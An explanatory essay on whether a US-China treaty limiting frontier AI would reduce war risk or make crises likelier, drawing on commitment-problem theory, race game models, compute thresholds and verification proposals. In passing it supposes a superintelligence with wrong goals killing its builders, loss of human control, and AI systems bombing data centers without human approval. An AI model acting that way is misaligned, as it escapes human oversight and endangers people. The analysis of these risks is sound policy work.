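# Would a treaty on frontier AI make war between the United States and China less likely, or a crisis more likely?

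## Why an AI race could lead to war, and what a treaty would limit

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some analysts fear that a government that expects its rival to gain a lasting lead might sabotage the rival's data centers, cut off its chips or attack it while it still can. A treaty limiting frontier AI might remove the reason to attack, but it might also create new disputes between the two governments, especially over suspected cheating. No treaty on frontier AI exists as of December 2026, and Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk. Evidence about the effects of one therefore comes from theory, formal models, engineering estimates, past arms control and recent diplomacy.

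Much of the fear concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a different definition from each contributor. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry is that either would give the state that owned it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

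### Training, compute and Taiwan

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, a computer gives the model some text or a practice task, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. "Compute" means the computing work this takes, or the chips that do it.

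Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can perform at most about 10^15 steps a second, so one chip would take more than 300 years to complete a run of that size. Developers therefore use tens of thousands of chips at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

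More compute tends to produce better models, and American companies have far more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Compute is also the easiest part of AI development for a treaty to limit, because inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can track ideas or code.

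American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but they rely on Taiwan to make them. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes this reliance in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system draws on 150 suppliers on the island. AMD's competing system relies on at least five Taiwan-based companies, and OpenAI turned to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture its first in-house chip. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because of a lack of labor and water.

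Chinese regulators have been weighing a ban that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. If they impose it, a war or blockade that stopped Taiwan's exports would hurt American AI more directly than Chinese AI, which is why Taiwan comes up so often in arguments about an AI treaty.

### How far China trails

The most recent estimate puts the gap at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best model whose weights anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a broad index of tests. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so single readings fluctuate.

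Estimates from earlier in 2026 gave the United States a longer lead. In April CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers in Washington had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

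That headline went too far. British and American government testers found the same model significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October finding that the best downloadable model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A fair estimate of the gap in late 2026 is perhaps three months on general tests and half a year in cyber, and a defense ministry would probably care more about the cyber gap.

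These figures all compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider or narrower, and neither government can be sure which.

### The commitment problem

The fear that an AI race could lead to war comes from what a lead of even a few months might turn into. The theory behind that fear is older than the AI race. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the premise that war harms everyone who fights it. For any war, there should therefore be a settlement, roughly in line with who would have won, that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Fearon asked why governments that can see this still go to war.

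Part of Fearon's answer is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than others do, and have reason to bluff. The other part, which matters more here, is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

Suppose one state is rising and another is declining. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it would promise to make only modest demands later. But once it is strong, it will do better by demanding more, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at Glance, argues that the guarantee "would be worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position." The declining state can foresee this. Even if the rising state conceded everything in dispute today, that might not make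 up for the years of worse terms to come. So the declining state may fight now, while its odds are better.

In Fearon's account, a declining state can choose war because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. This can happen even if neither side has misread the other or is especially greedy, and even if the declining state does not expect an invasion. His historical example is 1914, when Russia's military growth alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

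Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived how large a shift in power has to be for a declining state to prefer war. If both states care a good deal about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when the expected fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, is greater than the share the war would destroy. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy more than half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat is not enough.

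Those two examples come from putting numbers into Powell's formula, and they seem to be evidence against a deliberate nuclear war over AI. They are weaker evidence against sabotage or a blockade, because an attacker might expect to lose little by either. However, the formula assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently, and wrecking a data center would not do that.

AI could cause a very large and very fast shift in the balance of power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a small American lead might compound into a much larger one, until other governments feared for their countries' survival. They stress that a decisive advantage may not be technically possible. But a government could still act on the fear of one. Patell and Guest argue that ordinary promises would do little to calm that fear, because a penalty for breaking them that looks heavy today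 might look trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer and stronger.

People who apply the theory to AI disagree about how much danger it implies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Fearon's argument to conclude that there is a significant risk of war in the run-up to superintelligence. Fearon is more skeptical. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so war could start because they mistakenly believe a knockout blow is coming.

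It is also not obvious which country is in decline. If American companies are about to pull away, Beijing has the motive to attack. If China is catching up, as the three-month figure might suggest, some people in Washington could come to see the United States as the one in decline.

### Preventive attack, pre-emptive attack and crisis

Everything so far concerns preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is one a country makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. The difference is mostly one of time, since a preventive attacker is worried about the balance of power in one or five years rather than a strike that could come tonight. Writers often confuse the two, and the LessWrong post uses "pre-emptive" to describe preventive attack.

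Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to try. Powell showed that the logic of pre-emption is closely related to that of prevention. A state that waits gives the other side the chance to strike first, and if striking first is a big enough advantage, that chance alone amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. Judging by the historical record, Fearon considers preventive motives more common and important than pre-emptive ones.

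The distinction matters for a treaty because the remedies differ. Limits on AI development address the preventive motive, while quick and believable information about what the other side is doing helps against pre-emption.

A crisis is a confrontation in which both governments see a real chance of war. Most of what could go wrong under a treaty would start as a crisis, for example if one government found an unexplained data center and the other refused to let inspectors in. A crisis becomes a war only if it escalates, meaning that a government uses stronger means or raises the stakes, such as by moving from sanctions to a blockade or from a blockade to missile strikes. A treaty could well lead to more crises but fewer wars.

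### What a treaty could limit

"A treaty on frontier AI" could mean very different things. From the weakest to the strongest, it could require the parties to:

- **Notify incidents.** Each government tells the other when one of its AI systems has done something dangerous, such as breaking into a foreign network, so that the other does not take an accident for an attack. Neither side gives up any capability.
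- **Share test results.** The parties exchange findings on what their new models can do, including models they have not released. That eases the secrecy problem, but each side has to reveal some of its strengths and weaknesses.
- **Cap training runs.** No party trains a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP. This could slow the shift in power. It also calls for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the treaty, because a party that secretly went over the cap might gain a lead.
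- **Halt frontier development.** The parties stop building more capable models altogether. If everyone complies, the shift in power from new models stops too. If one party does not, it may be the only one moving.

Whether a treaty makes war less likely or a crisis more likely may depend on what it requires. Incident notices would not stop one side's lead from growing, so they could do little to reduce the other's motive for preventive war, but neither side would gain much from defection, meaning a breach of the treaty, open or secret. A halt to frontier AI development would address that motive directly, but it would also make defection far more valuable and leave both sides worried about breakout, a fast move from compliance to a capability that the treaty forbids.

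Theory gives a treaty some support. Fearon noted that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, since doing so may spare it an attack. He added that European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. But no higher authority enforces a treaty, and this one would concern a source of power. Fearon illustrates that difficulty with Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin, largely because it expected him to use the gain to press for more. The refusal led to war. A government asked to give up part of its AI lead, or to open its data centers to foreign inspectors, might reason the same way.

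Supporters of a treaty argue that it would lower the risk of war, because a state that no longer expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has much less reason to attack. Critics argue that it would raise the risk, because cheating, false alarms, enforcement and withdrawal would each give the two governments a new reason to confront each other. Others prefer to seek stability without a treaty, through deterrence, unilateral restraint or narrower cooperation.

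## The case that a treaty lowers the risk of war

The argument that a treaty would make war less likely has five premises:

1. Leaders in Washington or Beijing may come to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage.
2. A government that believes this, and expects to lose the race, has a reason to attack before it loses.
3. Neither side can hide a race from the other.
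4. A limit on AI development that each side can check would remove the fear behind the attack.
5. Both sides would rather accept such a limit than fight.

Analysts mostly dispute the first, second and fourth. The fifth is easy to accept if the only choice is between a treaty and a war, but a government might think it could refuse the treaty and race without provoking anyone.

### Why racing might provoke an attack

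*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build AGI. The idea was gaining influence in Washington, where a congressional commission had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do it. The paper works out what else follows from two assumptions that anyone who wants to race has to make: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. It does not forecast what AI will be able to do.

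The advantage would have to arrive very fast, before other states could catch up or step in. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, or nuclear-armed states could still deter the winner. But a rival that expects both has to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might conclude that a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, was less dangerous than waiting. It would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards nothing could deter the winner.

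Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases. First, its rival might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race. Second, the project might stay secret, but one that large would be visible in electricity use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, the rival might think it has a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Better security would keep foreign spies from stealing the leader's work and erasing its lead, but a rival that cannot steal the work has more reason to use force.

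Of the three, a close race probably best matches the real situation in late 2026. If Chinese models are about three months behind on general tests, Beijing has some reason to think it could still win the race and little reason to gamble on an attack. By the same reasoning, a larger American lead would increase the danger of a preventive attack.

These arguments depend on their assumptions, and someone who agrees with Fearon that AI will not defeat nuclear retaliation can reject both the race and the fear of an attack. There is also little evidence about how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players faced no real losses from attacking.

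### What leaders believe, and whether they would act on it

Some signs suggest that leaders could come to see AI as decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Patell and Guest write about AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently linked it to the power of the American state, although a private company, Google DeepMind, had built it.

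Rendall and colleagues doubt that the belief has spread very far. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it. They also think it is far from clear, judging by China's public statements and actions, that China is trying to build it before the United States does. Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race for survival either, since it has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is decent evidence of what the two governments think now, but much weaker evidence of what either would think if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

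They are also unsure that this belief would lead to an attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do the same if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

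A treaty could lower the risk of war even if an attack over AI is unlikely. But if hardly any government would launch such an attack, a treaty can remove only a little risk, and any new disputes it creates matter more by comparison.

### Whether each side would keep to a treaty

A common objection to a treaty is that both sides would sign and then cheat. The objection is correct if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back so long as the other does too. In their invented example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

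With those numbers, holding back can be the better choice even for a government that has little trust in its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends heavily on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2.

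Another example in the same paper is less reassuring. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds itself, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. To change that decision, a treaty would have to convince Washington that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 percent, which asks a lot more of the inspectors. (The example leaves out the risk of war, which would be a reason not to go ahead.)

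*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which two states each choose either to pause or to race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much of the prize goes to the winner, how sure they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. For some values both states pause, and for others both race. In some cases between these, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

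In a simplified model, two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all contest, and a state that races while the other pauses is sure to finish first. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophic loss of control is worth −C. Racing while the other pauses is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If both take the slow, safe route, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 0.5. Keeping to the pause is better if C is above about 2.3, meaning that losing control would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good. If the loser still got 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

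Anyone who takes the risk of human extinction seriously would put C far above either number. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think the perceived danger is rising. They also find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, as the United States and China roughly are. However, no state in their model can start a war, even one that is losing the race. Adding that possibility would presumably make racing less attractive, so the model may understate the case for a treaty.

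### The most detailed proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) contains the fullest draft of a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all three work, first published the draft in November 2025. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress toward superintelligence, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet, and MIRI suggests building up to it in stages.

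The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) is mainly meant to prevent human extinction, but keeping the peace between the United States and China is an explicit secondary aim. According to the *Summary*, governments that understood the danger might attack anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The agreement would give them alternatives, such as ways to check on each other, settle disputes, amend the rules and withdraw in an orderly way, and would allow force only as a last resort.

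The limits in the summary match those in the original draft:

| Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report any larger training run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model more additional training than this |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run of any kind |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must move any larger cluster of chips into a monitored facility |

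These limits are strict. The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^25 that leading companies passed years ago. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The threshold for chips follows from the thresholds for training. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could do little training.

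An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and could act only if both agreed. An earlier version gave the Council 15 members and let a majority decide most questions (If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence). The change probably makes the agreement easier for the two countries to accept, because others could no longer outvote them. It also seems to let either country block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, since the Council has to approve those inspections.

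### Whether a verified limit would remove the fear

Under a treaty that limits training, the leading country promises not to acquire a decisive advantage. Its rival can check that promise while it is still strong enough to respond if the leader breaks it. Without a treaty, the leader can only promise not to abuse the advantage once it has one, and the commitment problem makes that promise hard to believe. Patell and Guest add that the people in charge may change, and that a government with no aggressive plans today may develop some as dominance comes within reach.

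This only works if limiting compute limits AI. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that such improvements will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. MIRI would therefore restrict AI research as well as training. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk on an early draft of the plan, the speaker called checking a research ban one of its weak points.

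Breakout could also be very fast, because most of the world's AI chips would still exist and many would be running approved work. A site with 100,000 H100s at peak speed could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and a government would need time to prepare one. But if one side expelled the inspectors, the other might have only weeks to decide how to respond, and the motive for a preventive attack would return at once.

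If nobody can hide a race, a treaty should be easier to verify, though by less than it might seem. Katzke and Futerman argue that whatever would expose a secret project would also let inspectors verify a treaty. But developers have no reason to avoid huge, conspicuous data centers when there is no treaty, whereas Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government breaking a ban would try to spread the work over many smaller sites.

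The limits each government needs also depend on what it fears. A government that fears losing control of AI needs everyone to stop, while one that fears its rival mainly needs to avoid falling far behind, so a milder limit might be enough. A freeze could even make things worse for a government that fears its rival, if it left that government permanently behind.

### Why the leader might agree

A country losing the AI race has fairly clear reasons to want a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart describe how the country in the lead might end up in one too. In their scenario, an American company working with the US government develops an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. Beijing fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence quickly,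 and threatens war if development continues.

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States agrees to develop AI slowly, and lets China verify that it does, to avoid a war that might turn nuclear. Most of the monitoring is of the United States, because China has so little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart call the scenario plausible but do not present it as their main prediction. The scenario's threat of war did not materialize in early 2026.

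The deal could be better for the United States than the alternative, even though it looks lopsided. Patell and Guest, writing about American restraint in general, point out that a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States deliberately designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the capacity to win a nuclear war.

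Winning the race might not be worth much to the winner, either. Scher contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders along with everyone else. A country racing to stay ahead might have only a couple of months to prevent that. Katzke and Futerman add that even a superintelligence under full control would give a handful of Americans enough power to make a coup far more likely.

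One problem with the scenario is that China gets what it wants by threatening war. An American president might refuse to give in for fear of further demands, as Finland refused Stalin. A treaty negotiated before any ultimatum, with the same limits for both sides, would be easier to defend in Washington.

The leading country also has to worry that countries outside the treaty could overtake it while it paused. MIRI argues that a coalition could detect and deter such attempts without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the group's proposal to military alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison assumes that Washington and Beijing would both see superintelligence as such a threat.

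A treaty would stop the American lead from growing, and MIRI's two-member Council would give China an equal say despite its much smaller stock of chips. In return, China would have to give up the chance of overtaking the United States. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that chance keeps a follower racing even once the leader has paused, unless the follower is also sufficiently afraid of losing control.

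## The case that a treaty makes a crisis more likely

Many critics of an AI treaty argue only that it would fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, for example, criticizes Plan A, a proposal by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but cannot give the country a reason to keep accepting that rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

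If Friedman is right, the two governments would probably return to the race they are in now, with less trust between them. A treaty does harm only if it leaves them closer to war than the race would have. Showing this requires explaining how the treaty's failure would lead to a confrontation, which many critics do not try to do.

### Unequal compliance

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants limits on AI because it intends to break them. Their essay comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They write that American companies would obey a treaty because the law would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it caught up.

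Dodge and Hochberg add that AI is a general capability, which governments cannot count and cap as they do missiles. A single model might do legal work, phishing and protein design on the same day, without any change visible to an inspector. (According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument.) They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and have the United States develop AI as fast as it can.

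The point about legal work and phishing is a good objection to a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, but a much weaker one to a cap on training. Inspectors enforcing a cap count chips and operations, and do not need to know how a model will be used. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling hardware. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs will last five to ten years, but admit that enforcement has gaps. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If Washington can track hardware well enough to keep it from China, it can probably make large-scale cheating on a treaty difficult, although the treaty would also have to cover the chips that China makes itself.

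Some cheating would remain possible. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the people who wrote the plan, gives a median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The post puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the official ones, or coming close enough to force them to act, at around 20 percent, which is high for an estimate from a supporter. But it also estimates that an American secret project could divert about as much compute, so it gives little support to the idea that only China could cheat.

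Even if China did cheat, a crisis would not necessarily follow. Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. The example is a serious warning about treaties, but Versailles failed because the other powers knew Germany was violating it and did nothing.

Unequal compliance would outweigh the relief that a treaty brings only if China cheated enough to shift the balance of power, and the United States discovered that it was losing while it still had time to attack. If Washington found out earlier, it could restart its own program without much fear, and if it never found out, China would gain an advantage without a crisis.

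### A longer period of uncertainty

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone," when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody knows how close a rival is or how it would react to pressure. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She compares the pre-AGI zone to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other's nuclear intentions poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

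Kreps argues that leaders could use AGI to forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and that rival governments would misread each other less often if they shared some of those forecasts. She therefore concludes that moving quickly and openly toward AGI may be safer than "dragging development out in a fog of uncertainty."

Kreps does not apply this argument to a treaty, but by her reasoning, a treaty that stopped AI just short of AGI would hold both governments in the period she fears most. How much longer that period would last depends on the forecast. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so a ten-year halt would lengthen the wait by a third to two-thirds. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted AI that could do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. On his forecast, a ten-year halt starting now would extend the uncertainty from about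 one year to 11.

The uncertainty could also grow during the halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a cap on compute leaves room for progress in data and algorithms. After several years, each government might therefore be unsure what the other could produce with a permitted training run.

However, Kreps worries more about secrecy than slowness. Her case for speed assumes that governments can observe each other's test results and the scale of each other's training, but a race gives both sides reasons to hide this information. She recommends tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, and a treaty could require all three. Brundage adds that competition has already led companies to cut corners, often giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. The nuclear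 comparison can also support the case for a treaty, since the crises of 1945 to 1962 all came before Washington and Moscow had any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals.

Ending uncertainty would not necessarily bring peace either, because the commitment problem can cause a war even between governments that know the balance of power exactly. If one country got AGI first, the other might learn that it had lost.

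A treaty that lengthens the uncertain period makes a crisis more likely overall unless it reduces the yearly danger enough to compensate. If a treaty halved the yearly chance of a crisis but made the uncertain period three times as long, the expected number of crises would rise by half. That outcome seems most likely under a treaty that caps training but provides for few inspections and no exchange of test results. A treaty that made each side reveal more would carry less of this risk, though it might also expose military and commercial secrets.

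### Higher stakes

A treaty could also change what military planners believe about AI. Most policymakers may now dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but to justify a halt to frontier AI, presidents and party leaders would almost certainly have to tell their own officials, and probably the public, that the technology might decide who dominates the world or might kill everyone. Every military would then have to plan for a rival that broke the treaty. A violation would look like a threat to national survival, even if the violator had a more limited aim.

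No government today regards a large training run as an act of aggression, but under MIRI's draft the same run would break a treaty meant to prevent human extinction. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a ban and accepts that members may have to use military force against a country determined to press ahead.

The best reply is that governments would already be alarmed before they signed a treaty. They would be giving up a great deal of wealth and power, and would be unlikely to do so unless they thought the danger was extraordinary. Finke explicitly assumes that states willing to negotiate would probably regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Without a treaty, two governments that believed this might be alarmed by any large data center. A treaty would at least give them an agreed line between what is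 threatening and what is not, and an inspected data center on the right side of it should worry them less.

How leaders interpret a breach also depends on which danger they fear most. If they mainly fear losing control of AI, they might see a rival's cheating as recklessness by a company or an agency, because it endangers the rival too. If they mainly fear each other, the same breach looks like a bid for dominance.

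The higher stakes would outweigh the relief only if the treaty itself spread the belief that AI is decisive, and if breaches or false alarms were fairly common. A strict limit that companies often crossed by accident would be risky, but an agreement to report AI incidents would hardly raise the stakes.

### Stored-up pressure

Under Plan A, the two countries would hold back software from about 2030 but keep building data centers, partly so that they could run safer, less efficient kinds of AI. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects to this buildup of chips. The world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would therefore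 take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

The agreement would also let companies keep inventing algorithms that it forbade them to use, and would require them to publish those algorithms. A defector could therefore put years of banned ideas to work almost at once. Each government would know that the other might reach superintelligence within days, which would give it a stronger reason to act pre-emptively than it would have in a slower race.

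Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, made a similar argument about nuclear disarmament in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He expected countries that had given up nuclear weapons to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding them and to have targets picked out for attacks on each other's nuclear facilities. Whoever rebuilt a few weapons first could coerce the rest, so "the urge to preempt would dominate."

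In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that countries would never disarm unless they had concluded that a handful of bombs does not win wars, and that they would also have prepared a swift conventional response to any violation. The first part of this reply does not apply to AI, because governments would probably sign an AI treaty in the belief that a breakout could be decisive. But Schelling was worried about a world without a nuclear deterrent, and an AI treaty would leave both countries' nuclear weapons in place. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome those weapons, the side that lost a sudden AI race could still deter an attack.

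Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how accumulating compute would weaken an agreement over time. In the scenario, two countries pause AI development when the follower is six months behind, and their compute doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. In Powell's theory, the declining state can see power shifting, but in this scenario the visible gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same while the leader's time to respond shrinks.

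Gan then asks how long the agreement would be worth its cost. In the main example, keeping to it is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, both countries go back to racing, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent. As the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains by not racing. With Gan's illustrative costs, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

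These numbers depend heavily on the inputs, and a follower that relied less on copying the leader would leave less time. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and the agreement would not be worth making. But Gan finds that an agreement lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research, because the agreement is then worth more to each. The model does not include war, so by itself it supports only the claim that a treaty would fail. Concluding that a treaty would do harm also requires Davidson's claim that the renewed race would be much faster than the old one.

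*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra chips could easily leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed down. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," in which the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, the data centers would be easy to destroy, and both countries would fall back on smaller, agreed stocks of chips.

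Davidson doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy its rival's data centers after a breach. If China destroyed American data centers, it could expect to lose its own. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, but here it would keep the side that kept the treaty from enforcing it. Even a few days' hesitation might be fatal. Davidson raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

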